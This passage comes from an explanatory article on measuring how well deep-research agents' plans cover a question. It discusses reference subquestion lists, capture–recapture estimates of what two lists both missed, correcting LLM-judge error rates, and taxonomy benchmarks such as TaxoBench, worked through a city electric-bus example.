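Choubey and colleagues started with 90 questions based on expertise in the field and information about particular companies. A model then generated another 83 by analysing reports from OpenAI's and Google's research agents and from DeerFlow, an open-source one. Three account executives independently marked each of the 173 questions as relevant or not, and suggested missing ones. All three marked 104 as relevant. Choubey and colleagues kept those and added the executives' suggestions, for a total of 124.

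The executives therefore supplied 20 questions, about a sixth of the final checklist, that neither the original authors nor the model had contributed. They had a long list in front of them when they looked for gaps, so they probably missed some too. All three also had to agree, so the checklist lost any question that mattered for a reason only one of them knew.

The questions are not fully independent, because Choubey and colleagues went on to test the same three agents whose reports were used to generate them. An agent is likely to cover questions drawn from its own reports, which gives it an advantage. This probably doesn't undermine their main result, since their own system still scored higher on coverage, with 3.99 out of 5 using only public search, compared with 3.53 for OpenAI's agent and 3.51 for Google's. But it makes the 83 questions less useful for finding omissions, because a model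 working from the reports would be unlikely to produce a question about a topic that all three agents overlooked.

People should also keep control of how the criteria are worded. When Sharma and colleagues had a model expand and rephrase their finished criteria, judges agreed with human graders much less. For reports by Google's agent, agreement fell from 0.76 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Including short examples in the criteria raised agreement slightly, from 0.73 to 0.76 for the same agent.

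### Gaps in the reference list

The main objection to all these methods is that the reference list has gaps too. If neither the agent nor the list's author thinks of depot charging, the plan can get full marks even though the city can't charge its buses.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricAtlas*, measured how much a single expert leaves out. They collected 3,079 Chinese financial research reports and sorted them into 99 types, such as analyses of oil and gas producers. For each type they identified the questions that kept coming up, 921 in all. They then checked how many of a type's questions a given number of reports covered:

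| Reports used for each type | Share of the type's questions covered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51% |
| 3 | 79% |
| 10 | 96% |

Some omissions in a single report are reasonable, since a question that suits most oil companies may not suit a particular one. But a list based on one report would miss many of the questions other professionals ask.

These gaps also inflate the agents' scores. When Wang and colleagues scored ten agents using only the questions from the expert report behind each task, scores rose by 10.5 points on average. Removing the same number of questions at random raised them by only 1.2 points. One reason is that a single report contains more of the questions most analysts ask, which agents handle better. The tasks may also have steered agents towards what the source report emphasised. The choice of report affected the ranking too, as a different agent came first in 24% of trials when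 the researchers used one randomly chosen report for each type, compared with 7% when they kept equally many random questions.

Ten reports may not be enough elsewhere. The 96% is a share of the questions found in the same collection of reports, so it excludes any question that no analyst asked.

A list taken from one source can also include too much. One *DeepResearch Bench II* task is to review research on generative AI and the labour market. Its criteria require two studies, one on AI help with scientific writing and one comparing doctors' and a chatbot's replies to patients. Meituan's agent wrote a report of about 121,000 characters, left out both studies and scored 11.4%. Another expert could write a good review without either study, though Meituan treats their omission as a gap in coverage. When a plan fails to match a list item, the evaluator still has to decide whether the item is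 core.

Several people have built lists from other sources. *DRBench Pro*, for example, bases its criteria on Wikipedia. Every source leaves something out, and it would help to know roughly how much.

### Estimating what two lists both missed

Capture–recapture estimation, a method from ecology, can give a rough answer. According to *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012), Petersen developed the simplest version in 1896 to count migrating fish, and Lincoln arrived at it independently in 1930 for waterfowl. A biologist catches and tags some fish, releases them, and later takes a second catch. If half of the second catch has tags, the first catch probably included about half of all the fish.

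Two independent lists of subquestions can serve as the two catches. Suppose Ana writes 10 questions about the buses, and Ben writes 8 without seeing hers. Five questions appear on both lists.

1. Ana found 5 of Ben's 8 questions, or 62.5%.
2. If Ben's questions are a fair sample of all the relevant ones, Ana found about 62.5% of those too.
3. Ana's 10 questions are then 62.5% of the total, so the total is 10 / 0.625 = 16. The usual formula gives the same result in one step: 10 × 8 / 5 = 16.
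4. Together, the lists contain 10 + 8 − 5 = 13 different questions.
5. About 16 − 13 = 3 questions are therefore on neither list.

The method can't say what the three questions are. It only suggests that a third author would be worthwhile.

With lists this short, the estimate is rough. For small numbers, researchers often use Chapman's version of the formula, which adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses it to estimate how many cases two sources of health data both missed. For Ana and Ben, it gives an estimated total of (11 × 9 / 6) − 1 = 15.5 questions, 2.5 of which are missing from both lists.

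A bigger difficulty is deciding which questions match. Ana may have written "Can the depot charge the whole fleet overnight?" and Ben "Is the local grid strong enough?" If the evaluator first counts these as the same question and later decides they are different, the overlap falls from 5 to 4. The estimated total rises to 20, the lists contain 14 different questions between them, and the estimated number missing from both doubles from 3 to 6.

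### Why the estimate is usually too low

The formula assumes that Ana's chance of thinking of a question doesn't depend on whether Ben thought of it. This assumption fails if they have the same training, because they tend to think of the same questions. The more alike they are, the more questions they both miss and the more the formula underestimates the total. Suppose there are 16 relevant questions, but Ana and Ben are both transport economists and share 7 questions instead of 5. Their lists now contain 11 different questions, so they missed 5 questions instead of 3. But the formula estimates a total of 10 × 8 / 7 = 11.4, which suggests they missed almost none.

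Two copies of the same model are an extreme case. If every question on the shorter list also appears on the longer one, the formula gives an estimate of zero missing questions.

Even authors who have nothing in common will share more questions than the formula assumes, because some questions are easier to think of than others. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* identifies the key assumption that every item is equally likely to be found. Suppose the bus question has 20 relevant subquestions, 10 obvious and 10 obscure, and each author independently thinks of 8 obvious ones and 2 obscure ones. On average, they will share 6.8 questions (6.4 obvious and 0.4 obscure) and find 13.2 between them. The formula would put the total at 10 × 10 / 6.8, or about 14.7, which means the authors missed about 1.5. They actually missed 6.8, nearly all of them obscure.

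The formula can also overestimate the total. If Ana agrees to cover finance and Ben engineering, they might share only 2 questions, and the formula would give a total of 40. Authors should therefore have different backgrounds but the same brief. For the buses, a depot engineer and a council finance officer would be a good pair, as long as each tries to cover the whole question. Such a pair will still overlap on the obvious questions, so it's best to treat the result as a minimum. A high estimate is a good reason to keep looking, but the lists may still be missing questions when the estimate is low.

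With more than two authors, evaluators can use the statistician Anne Chao's 1984 formula. It also estimates a lower bound on the number of missing items, f₁² / (2f₂), where f₁ is the number of items on exactly one list and f₂ the number on exactly two. If five authors produce 6 questions that appear once and 4 that appear twice, at least 36 / 8 = 4.5 questions are probably still missing.

### Where people have used it

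People have used capture–recapture for several kinds of search where the total is unknown. In quality control, the two catches are two inspectors' lists of defects. The usual aim is to estimate the total number of defects, but *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) instead estimates a defect rate from how many defects each inspector alone found and how many both found. Epidemiologists widely use capture–recapture to estimate how complete disease registers are, according to *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews*.

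Literature searching is closer to our problem, since a reviewer can't see which papers a search missed. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* applies the method to literature reviews and calls it surprising that reviewers don't normally estimate how many papers they have missed. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) uses Chao's formula to decide when people screening papers with a computer's help can stop. It also cites a version for undetected software errors that allows for correlation, the problem Ana and Ben have when both are economists.

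A few papers have used these estimators with language models. *Mark-Evaluate* (2020) scores machine-written text by how accurately the estimators work on a mix of generated and human samples. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses Chao's approach to estimate how many distinct items repeated sampling hasn't yet produced. It notes that the draws aren't fully independent, because each sampler produces its items in one batch. Asking a model for twenty subquestions at once creates the same problem, because the model generates each one with the earlier ones in its context.

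None of these works estimates how many subquestions a research plan is missing, but the arithmetic would be the same. An evaluator who delegates this calculation to an agent should check the agent's work. In *Apodex Discovery* (2026), an agent had to use capture–recapture to estimate how many unique documents several overlapping sources held. The agent named the method in its answer, but it had scaled up from a small sample and never used the downloaded data that would have shown the overlap.

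## Matching a plan against a question list

Once Ana and Ben have merged their lists, an evaluator has to decide which of their questions the agent's plan covers. The same bus plan can score 50% or 20% on the same list, depending on how strictly the evaluator matches the plan's items to the questions.

### The procedure

Search researchers have done something similar since 2003, when TREC, a series of community evaluations of search systems, began grading answers against lists of short facts called nuggets. An assessor writes the list, labels each nugget "vital" or "okay", and marks which nuggets each answer contains. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, adapted the method so that a language model can write the list, do the marking, or both. Their main score is the share of vital nuggets that an answer fully supports.

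Evaluators can check a research plan in much the same way, with questions in place of facts:

1. Split compound items. "Battery replacement and disposal" asks about both a cost and a waste problem, and a plan can include one without the other.
2. Compare each list item with the plan separately. In Fox and colleagues' tests on clinical notes, separate verdicts caught more omissions than one overall score.
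3. Mark each list item as covered, partly covered or absent, and note which planned item earned the mark.
4. Score the core items separately, or give them more weight.
5. Report the absent items by name, with the core ones first.

The last step matters most to the user, because a city official who learns only that the plan scored 50% still doesn't know what to add to it.

Planned items that match nothing on the list are also worth checking. Some are padding, but others may be good questions that should be added to the list.

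### Scoring the bus plan

Suppose the reviewers decide that six of the ten items on the bus list are core, because a plausible answer to any of them could change the recommendation. The table shows marks from two evaluators. The lenient one accepts any planned item on the same topic, while the strict one also checks that the planned item includes the specific point on the list.

| Reference list | Core? | Planned item | Lenient mark | Strict mark |
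|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lifetime cost | Yes | Cost | Covered | Partly covered |
| 2. Winter range | Yes | Range | Covered | Partly covered |
| 3. Depot charging and grid capacity | Yes | None | Absent | Absent |
| 4. Emissions including power generation | Yes | Emissions | Covered | Partly covered |
| 5. Air quality | No | Air quality | Covered | Covered |
| 6. Battery replacement and disposal | No | None | Absent | Absent |
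| 7. Staff retraining | No | None | Absent | Absent |
| 8. Cities that paused or reversed the switch | Yes | None | Absent | Absent |
| 9. Subsidies | No | Subsidies | Covered | Covered |
| 10. Alternatives such as trolleybuses | Yes | None | Absent | Absent |

With lenient marks, the plan covers 5 of 10 items, including 3 of the 6 core items, and "future trends" still matches nothing. With strict marks, it fully covers only 2 items, neither of them core.

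Items 3 and 6 each combine two questions. Splitting them would lower the lenient score to 5 of 12, or 3 of 7 for core items, even though the plan hasn't changed. Percentages are therefore comparable only between plans scored against the same list by the same rules. The named gaps are more stable, since under either set of marks the official learns that the plan leaves out depot charging, the experience of cities that turned back, and the alternatives to battery buses.

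Scoring core items separately makes no difference to the lenient percentage here, because the plan misses half of each group. It would matter for a plan that covered lifetime cost, air quality, batteries, retraining and subsidies, which would also score 5 of 10 but cover only one of the six core items.

### Why a vague item can seem to cover everything

Suppose the agent had planned to study "challenges" instead of "future trends". Depot charging, battery disposal, staff retraining and the problems that made other cities turn back are all challenges, so a lenient evaluator could mark all four as covered, raising the plan's score from 5 of 10 to 9 of 10. Yet the agent could finish its work on "challenges" after reading two articles about high purchase prices, without researching any of the four.

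It's better for an evaluator to ask whether the agent could complete a planned item without looking into the list item than to ask whether the list item falls under it. Almost any list item falls under a planned item as broad as "challenges". An agent could complete "range" without looking into winter range, so the table's strict marks treat winter range as only partly covered.

Evaluators can also require the judge to quote the words in the plan that match each list item. If the judge quotes a single word, such as "challenges", for four different items, a person skimming the results will notice. The agent can then break "challenges" down into specific questions before the evaluator scores the plan again, as long as the agent doesn't see the list.

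Vague items on the reference list cause the same problem, because almost any plan covers an item like "infrastructure". Pradeep and colleagues' prompt limits each nugget to 12 words, which at least discourages items that bundle several points.

When the question list is a tree, evaluators must also decide whether a plan that covers the details under a branch gets credit for the branch. *DRBench Pro*, which scores reports, gives partial credit for this in its breadth score. A separate depth score measures how far a report follows connected points. The rankings of 16 agents differed considerably between the two scores, so an agent that touches on every major topic may still skip many of the questions under those topics.

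### What to do with "partly covered"

The middle mark is useful but hard to apply consistently. Pradeep and colleagues had people and GPT-4o grade answers against the same lists. On one set of questions, people chose "partial support" for 6.6% of judgments and GPT-4o chose it for 18.7%. Sharma and colleagues measured agreement between model judges and people, where 1 is perfect agreement. It was between 0.53 and 0.57 with three marks and between 0.72 and 0.76 with two. Some of that increase is expected because two marks leave fewer ways to disagree, but it's large enough to suggest that the middle mark is hard for judges to apply.

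A sensible compromise is to keep "partly covered" in the notes but count it as absent in the strict score, as TREC's main score does. The notes then show the user where a small edit would fix the plan, such as adding "in winter" to "range". Reporting the lenient score next to the strict one shows how much the result depends on the plan's wording. For the bus plan, the two scores differ on three items, all of them core.

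### The origin of subquestion coverage

Xie, Laban and colleagues (2024), in *Do RAG Systems Cover What Matters?*, introduced subquestion coverage as a way to grade answer engines, which search the web and write a short answer with citations. They chose 200 complex questions from Rosset and colleagues' collection and had GPT-4 write about 20 subquestions for each, or around 4,000 in total. GPT-4 then sorted the subquestions into three types:

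- A core subquestion is central to the topic and answers the main question at least in part.
- A background subquestion is optional and adds context.
- A follow-up subquestion isn't needed for the answer, but a reader might ask it afterwards.

For the question of whether fresh or frozen vegetables are healthier, a core subquestion is how freezing affects nutrients. Which freezing methods are common is a background subquestion, and how cost and taste differ is a follow-up.

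People often disagree about these types. Five annotators sorted 200 of the subquestions, and Xie and colleagues treated the majority's choice as correct. The average annotator matched it 74.6% of the time, with 79.2% for follow-up subquestions, 76.8% for core and 64.3% for background. For example, annotators disagreed about whether a subquestion on current natural gas reserves was core to explaining a recent rise in gas prices or merely helpful.

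The 74.6% is probably a little too high, because each annotator's own vote counted towards the majority. GPT-4's labels didn't count towards it, but still matched it 84.8% of the time when the prompt included examples and 77.5% without them. A model therefore seems to be at least as good as a single person at predicting what most people would call core. These results suggest that another reviewer would change some of the labels on the bus list. If that reviewer also labelled subsidies core, the lenient core score would be 4 of 7.

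To measure coverage, Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4 a text and a subquestion and asked whether any part of the text answered the subquestion and, if so, which part. GPT-4's judgments matched people's on 83 of 100 samples.

### Retrieved but not answered

Xie and colleagues applied this judge to each engine's answer and also to the pages that the engine had used as sources. For core subquestions, the results were:

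| | You.com | Perplexity | Bing Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and answered | 33% | 45% | 42% |
| Retrieved but not answered | 32% | 18% | 25% |
| Answered but not retrieved | 9% | 9% | 7% |
| Neither retrieved nor answered | 26% | 28% | 26% |
| **Total answered** | **42%** | **54%** | **49%** |

The engines missed about half of the core subquestions. They still prioritized these, answering only 14% to 20% of background subquestions and 9% to 17% of follow-up ones.

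When an engine retrieved the material but didn't use it, the failure occurred in the writing. Such failures account for more than half of the core subquestions that You.com missed (32 of 58 percentage points), but less than two-fifths of those that Perplexity missed. When the material is in neither the retrieved pages nor the answer, the engine may have searched for it without success or never searched for it. Most planning omissions would be in this group, but the table can't separate them from failed searches because it doesn't record what the engines planned.

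The small "answered but not retrieved" group probably consists mostly of subquestions the models could answer from their training. Some may also be in the group because Xie and colleagues used the engines' citations to reconstruct what they had retrieved, which would miss any page an engine retrieved but didn't cite.

The 50% figure is a poor guide to today's deep research agents. It comes from 2024 products that Xie and colleagues asked for answers of about 300 words, and the answers averaged 272 words. In each of the three decompositions printed in the paper, GPT-4 labelled between 11 and 13 subquestions as core, which would leave a little over 20 words per subquestion. The label was also broader than our definition of a core subquestion. For example, GPT-4 counted the effect of urbanisation on the carbon cycle as core, although someone could reasonably explain how human activity affects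 the carbon cycle without discussing cities separately.

The scores reflect something readers value. On 500 pairs of answers, choosing the one with higher core coverage matched people's preference 78% of the time, compared with 71% when GPT-4 picked the better answer directly. Accuracy rose to 82% when Xie and colleagues combined all three types, with weights of 1 for core, 0.5 for background and −1 for follow-up. They also used core subquestions to improve a search system's answers. Readers apparently dislike short answers that spend space on side issues, but that is a weak reason to give follow-up items a negative weight in a plan, where an extra subquestion mainly adds search time.

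To use the method on a plan, an evaluator has to change the judge's instructions so that the judge checks whether the plan commits the agent to investigating each subquestion. A judge looking for answers would mark every item as absent, because a plan doesn't contain any.

### Correcting a score for the judge's mistakes

A judge that disagrees with people on 17 of 100 samples can distort the coverage score, because its two kinds of mistake don't necessarily cancel out. Sensitivity is the share of covered items that the judge correctly marks as covered. Specificity is the share of uncovered items that it correctly marks as uncovered. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

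true coverage = (observed coverage + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Xie and colleagues reported only overall agreement, so we have to assume the two rates. If both are 0.83, You.com's core coverage of 42% becomes

(0.42 + 0.83 − 1) / (0.83 + 0.83 − 1) = 0.25 / 0.66 ≈ 38%

To check this, suppose an engine really covers 38 of 100 core subquestions. The judge correctly marks 83% of those as covered, or about 31.5, and wrongly marks 17% of the other 62 as covered, or about 10.5. The observed total is therefore 42.

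Low scores come out too high because there are many uncovered items for the judge to accept by mistake, and high scores come out too low because there are many covered items for it to reject by mistake. When the two error rates are equal, the dividing line is 50%, so correcting for the errors raises Perplexity's 54% to about 56%. The correction also widens the gap between Perplexity and You.com from 12 points to 18.

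The assumption of equal rates matters more than the formula. Suppose the judge also disagreed with people on 17% of You.com's core subquestions. If it wrongly marked all of those as covered, true coverage would be 42 − 17 = 25%. If it wrongly marked them all as not covered, true coverage would be 42 + 17 = 59%. Overall agreement of 83% is consistent with anything in between.

Evaluators should therefore measure both rates by having people label a sample that includes enough covered and uncovered items. Even with 50 hand-labelled examples of each kind, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives the corrected score of 38% a margin of roughly 12 points on either side. In one of their examples, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, they needed about 200 labelled examples to get an interval less than 10 points wide. They suggest starting with around 10 of each kind, then labelling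 more of whichever kind contributes more to the uncertainty.

A judge's error rates may also differ between agents. For example, it might be more generous to an agent that writes long, polished plans. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that evaluators justify using one set of error rates for several systems, and warns that a small remaining bias can reverse the result when two systems are nearly tied.

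Some evidence suggests that strong systems are harder to judge. In *Autorubric* (2026), two model judges graded three research systems on 931 criteria and agreed 78.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.65 for the weakest system and 0.40 for the strongest. It fell to 0.31 on the strongest system's core criteria. Kappa tends to drop when most verdicts are the same, as they may be for a system that meets most criteria, so these figures may somewhat understate the judges' reliability. Still, an evaluator especially needs a reliable verdict when a good plan has one serious gap.

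### Why one plan needs a person to check it

The correction adjusts an average over many items, so it doesn't show which of the judge's verdicts on the bus plan are wrong. Pradeep and colleagues found that automatic grading matched human grading less closely on single questions than overall. They compared fully automatic grading with grading by people who had edited the lists and done the marking themselves. The two overall rankings of the systems had a correlation of 0.89, where 1 means an identical order. When the systems were ranked on one question at a time, the average correlation was only 0.49. It rose to 0.66 when people edited the list and the model did only the marking.

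A developer can therefore use an automatic score to see which of several agents covers more on average, but the score is weak evidence about the one plan that the city is about to approve. The bus list has ten items, so a person can review the verdicts on that plan in a few minutes.

If the judge wrongly marks depot charging as absent, the reviewer can check the plan and find it, but if the judge wrongly marks it as covered, the gap won't appear in the results and nobody will look for it. It therefore makes sense to use a strict judge for finding omissions and accept some false alarms. GPT-4o tended to be slightly stricter than the human assessors in Pradeep and colleagues' tests, but this might not hold with a different prompt or model.

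### A benchmark that scores the plan itself

Most coverage scores measure finished answers, but *ADRA-Bank* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) scored plans directly, using 200 academic questions. For each question, specialists wrote the plan that would lead an agent to a published paper's findings, with about nine subtasks on average. GPT-4o then compared every subtask in the agent's plan with every subtask in the specialists' plan.

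This gives two scores. Recall, which we have called coverage, is the share of the specialists' subtasks that the agent's plan matches. Precision is the share of the agent's subtasks that match one of theirs, so it falls when the plan contains extras. With lenient marks, the bus plan's recall is 5 of 10 and its precision is 5 of 6.

Of the five agents tested, only Gemini showed its plan. Its average recall was 25.4% for questions based on research papers and 31.0% for those based on review articles. Gemini probably covers more than 25% of what is necessary, because each reference plan follows the outline of just one paper. For a question about using biochar (a charcoal-like material) in concrete, the specialists' plan includes a subtask on hydration and microstructural evidence for the design of a shell around the biochar. Another competent researcher might investigate the same question without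 that step.

A single plan is also weak evidence of how well an agent plans. On 20 of the questions, Guo and colleagues had Gemini plan three times and kept the best result. The overlap with the specialists' plans, which is lower when subtasks are missing or extra, rose from 23% to 40%. Someone evaluating an agent, rather than one plan, should score several of its plans for the same question.

Better plans can lead to better reports. When Guo and colleagues gave OpenAI's agent the specialists' plans, its accuracy on true-or-false statements about the papers rose from 58.65% to 70.93%. Gemini's accuracy hardly improved, from about 60% to 60.5%. Part of OpenAI's gain may come from hints in the plans, since the specialists based both the plans and the statements on the same papers. An agent would probably gain less from a good plan written without knowing the answer.

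### Checking the plan against the user's own words

All of this requires a reference list. The check that Zhan and colleagues used to find neglected parts of a user's request, which belongs to their benchmark DeepHalluBench, doesn't need one. Its formula is:

neglect = number of parts that no action addressed / number of all parts

A lower score is better. The actions are all the steps the agent planned during its run, including any it added halfway through.

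To decide which parts an action addresses, the method ranks all the parts by their relevance to that action. It then looks for the elbow, the point where the relevance scores drop sharply, and keeps the parts above it. Suppose a city asks an agent to plan the replacement of its 60 diesel buses with electric ones by 2030 without raising fares. With invented relevance scores, two of the agent's actions might look like this:

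| Action | Electric replacement | 60 buses | By 2030 | No fare rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find prices for a fleet of electric buses | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Find manufacturers' delivery times | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.12 |

For the first action, the scores drop sharply after "60 buses", so it addresses the replacement and the fleet size. The second action addresses the replacement and the deadline. Together they address three of the four parts. If no other action addresses fares, neglect is 25%.

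The cut-off is relative, which could make the check too generous. Every action has a most relevant part, even if it isn't very relevant to any part, so without a minimum score a pointless search would still get credit. An action also counts as soon as the agent plans it, whether or not the search finds anything useful.

The next table gives the results for the five agents whose plans were visible. Grok's web page didn't show its planning, so Zhan and colleagues couldn't score it. The last column shows the share of planned actions that strayed from the request or misread it.

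| Agent | Parts of the request neglected | Actions that strayed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| Qwen | 10.5% | 1.9% |
| Perplexity | 18.4% | 3.1% |
| Gemini | 18.8% | 0.4% |
| Salesforce | 28.5% | 2.2% |

An agent can evidently stay on topic throughout its research and still leave out part of the topic. Gemini's agent almost never strayed, but it skipped nearly a fifth of what users had specified. OpenAI's agent skipped the least and strayed the most.

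To make the test difficult, Zhan and colleagues ran two open-source agents on 322 requests from three existing benchmarks and kept the 25 from each benchmark on which the agents made the most errors. They then added 25 requests that they had altered to have no correct answer. Half of the final 100 requests call for a short, specific answer. Errors of this general type were more common on those, so the rates for open questions alone are probably lower than the rates in the table.

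Two annotators checked the evaluation method on 20 execution records, which contained about 8,800 judgments. In the first round, they found discrepancies in 71% of the units they reviewed. After two rounds of changes to the prompts, the rate fell to about 4%. They seem to have used the same 20 records throughout, so the error rate on new records may be higher.

The check misses anything the user didn't state, and it can also lose background that the user did state, because the prompt for splitting the request into parts includes an instruction to leave background out. If a user mentions that the city is in northern Finland, the model may drop the fact that makes winter range a core subquestion. Short requests are also a problem because they have few parts to check. "Should a mid-sized city replace its diesel buses with electric ones?" has perhaps two parts, and an agent could address both,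 and get a perfect neglect score of zero, by looking up what electric buses cost a city of that size.

Longer requests make the check more useful. If the city asks for a plan that works "within our depot's grid capacity", an agent that ignores the depot will lose marks.

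## Comparing a plan with an expert outline or a map of the subject

On a flat list, the bus plan's five missing items are simply five gaps. An outline groups related questions under shared headings, so a reviewer can tell whether a plan has missed a few details or a whole branch, meaning a main heading and everything under it. Here is one way to arrange the ten items, using the lenient marks:

| Branch | In the plan | Missing |
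|---|---|---|
| Money | Lifetime cost, subsidies | Nothing |
| Running the service | Winter range | Depot charging, batteries, staff retraining |
| Environment | Emissions, air quality | Nothing |
| Whether to switch at all | Nothing | Cities that reversed the switch, alternatives such as trolleybuses |

The second branch needs more detail, some of it core. The fourth is empty, so the agent would research the consequences of buying battery buses without asking whether they are the right choice. This omission is hard to see in a list that separates the two missing items.

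Someone else might put trolleybuses under "money", as a cheaper option, and put the cities that turned back under "running the service". The plan would then have no empty branch, but it would still miss the same five items.

### How to compare two trees

A reviewer can compare a plan with an outline in three steps:

1. Match the headings by meaning, since two authors rarely use the same words. Software usually does this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Headings with similar meanings get a similarity close to 1, and unrelated ones get a similarity close to 0.
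2. Count how many of the outline's main branches have a match in the plan, either for the branch itself or for something under it. The bus plan matches three of four, so its recall of main branches is 75%.
3. Compare the structure, meaning which headings sit under which.

Main branches are compared before details because a plan that omits a branch also omits the details under it. A difference in how topics are arranged is weaker evidence of an omission. For example, an agent that puts trolleybuses under "cost" may look up only their price, but it has still planned to look at them.

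Matching two outlines takes judgment even when both are in view. *TAXOALIGN* (Lahiri, Hou and Sanyal, 2025) shows an expert's outline of research on generating images of people next to one from its own system. The expert's has five main branches: data-driven methods, knowledge-guided methods, hybrid methods, applications, and datasets and evaluation metrics. The system's has four: training data, techniques, applications, and evaluation metrics and datasets. Only the last two of the expert's branches have obvious counterparts. Data-driven methods can reasonably be matched with "techniques", which includes diffusion models, because those models learn from data. Nothing in the system's outline clearly corresponds to knowledge-guided or hybrid methods, so a reviewer should look into those two first.

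### Heading recall

An early score for outlines, heading soft recall, comes from STORM, a 2024 system that writes Wikipedia-style articles after simulating conversations between a topic expert and writers with different perspectives. Lahiri and colleagues later adapted the score to taxonomies (trees that sort a subject into categories).

The score starts with a soft count, in which headings that mean the same thing share one vote. Each heading counts as 1 divided by the sum of its similarities to every heading in the list, including itself. Two identical headings therefore count as half each. Then

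heading soft recall = (soft count of the reference + soft count of the plan − soft count of both lists joined) / soft count of the reference

Suppose the reference has "cost" and "charging", the plan has "cost" and "subsidies", and different headings have a similarity of 0. Each list has a soft count of 2. The joined list has a soft count of 3, because "cost" is in both lists but counts only once. Recall is (2 + 2 − 3) / 2, or 50%.

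This works less well with real headings. *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang et al., 2026) proves that two outlines with the same headings get a perfect score even if the headings sit under the wrong parents. That does little harm when the goal is to find omissions. A bigger problem is that the score can exceed 100%. If the reference's only heading perfectly matches two unrelated headings in the plan, recall is 167%.

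The scores also seem much too high. Seven research agents' outlines scored between 76% and 91%, but GPT-4o rated their coverage at only about 2 out of 5 when it compared them with the experts' outlines. Qwen's agent had the highest heading recall but found just 4% of the papers the experts had cited, while OpenAI's o3 agent had the lowest heading recall and found the most papers, at 21%. Headings within one field are probably similar enough to raise the score even when they don't really match.

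### Other ways to score the structure

Lahiri and colleagues add two measures of their own. The first compares the trees' average degree, the average number of links per heading. A tree with N headings always has N − 1 links, so its average degree is 2(N − 1)/N whatever its shape. Their printed formula divides the total degrees instead of the averages, but those also depend only on N. Either way, the measure compares only the sizes of the trees. A plan with ten headings gets the same score whether it spreads them over four branches or puts nearly all of them under "cost".

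Their second measure lists the headings level by level, starting with the main branches, and compares the two lists using standard measures of text similarity. This partly accounts for whether a topic is at the right level. But a plan can score lower for putting the environment before money, even though branches have no natural order.

Zhang and colleagues avoid that problem with an edit distance that ignores the order of branches. The distance is the smallest total of edits that turns one tree into the other, where adding or deleting a heading counts as 1 and renaming one counts as between 0 and 1, depending on how much the meaning changes. This suits their purpose but not ours, because it penalizes moving a topic more than omitting it. A plan that moves trolleybuses from "whether to switch at all" to "money" adds 2 to the distance, for one deletion and one addition, while a plan that leaves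 them out adds only 1.

Lahiri and colleagues' method of obtaining reference outlines may be more useful to a plan reviewer than their scores. They extracted 460 outlines from the headings of published computer science surveys. When they checked ten against outlines made by hand, the extraction had recovered 94% of the hand-made paths from heading to root, and 84% of the extracted paths were correct. A city official could extract an outline in a similar way from the contents page of a transport agency's report, but should keep more of the headings. Lahiri and colleagues discard any that contain words such as "background" or "future", which would remove a branch on future electricity demand.

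### Separating finding from organising

Zhang and colleagues built TaxoBench from 72 highly cited surveys of research on language models. Each survey has a figure that sorts the field into a tree. Annotators copied the trees and placed 3,815 cited papers in them.

The benchmark has two modes. In Deep Research mode, an agent gets only the topic and has to find and organise papers. In Bottom-Up mode, a model gets the experts' papers and only has to organise them, so poor results there can't be due to failed searches.

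The first table gives results for finding papers. Zhang and colleagues tested o3 in late 2025 and the other three later, with a neutral description of the topic because agents given a survey's exact title can find the survey itself.

| Agent | Experts' papers found | Listed papers that the experts cited | Papers listed per survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20.9% | 29.3% | 35 |
| Kimi-K3 | 20.9% | 18.7% | 66 |
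| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23.8% | 13.7% | 94 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 25.1% | 8.0% | 171 |

The newer agents find slightly more of the experts' papers, mainly by listing more papers. The published recall figures pool all the branches of the subject, so they don't show how much of it an agent skipped. An agent that finds a quarter of the papers might have found a few in every branch or nearly all of them in one. Because TaxoBench maps each paper to a branch, an evaluator could tell these cases apart by counting the branches in which an agent found nothing.

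Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4o judged 77.5% of 1,000 model-made trees to be missing core branches. They consider this weak evidence because they have no comparable figure for the experts' trees. The results for another supposed fault, overlap between neighbouring headings, support this caution. GPT-4o flagged it in 75.9% of the models' trees, and an automatic version of the check flagged it in 80.6% of the experts' trees.

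The clearest result in Bottom-Up mode is that models build shallower trees than experts do. The experts' trees average 4.86 levels, while the models' averages ranged from 2.99 to 3.97 over 70 runs with different models and settings. A shallow research plan would have broad headings such as "operations" with few specific questions beneath them.

Asking for more levels doesn't fix this. When told to build about five levels, GPT-5 matched the experts' average depth exactly, but two-thirds of its lowest categories held a single paper, compared with 17% of the experts'. A plan with many levels isn't necessarily thorough, so a reviewer should check whether the lower levels contain useful distinctions.

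Scoring the content of the trees proved harder. Zhang and colleagues' path score compares the chain of headings above each paper in the two trees. For each paper, it adds up the differences in meaning between matched headings, plus 1 for every extra heading in the longer chain. If the total is J, the paper's score is 1/(1 + J). All 16 current model configurations scored between 28% and 30%, but a tree that puts every paper into one category scores 27.5%, so the raw score is almost useless for judging the models.

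When Zhang and colleagues trimmed the experts' trees to the same depth as each model's, the scores spread out to between 32% and 42%. On ten surveys, two people who built trees from scratch averaged 54%, compared with 41% for Kimi-K3, the model that grouped those papers most like the experts. The human average may be too high because someone may have remembered a survey, despite instructions to report any that seemed familiar. One human tree printed in the paper has almost the same branches as the expert's, with the same papers in each group.

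### A map built from Wikipedia

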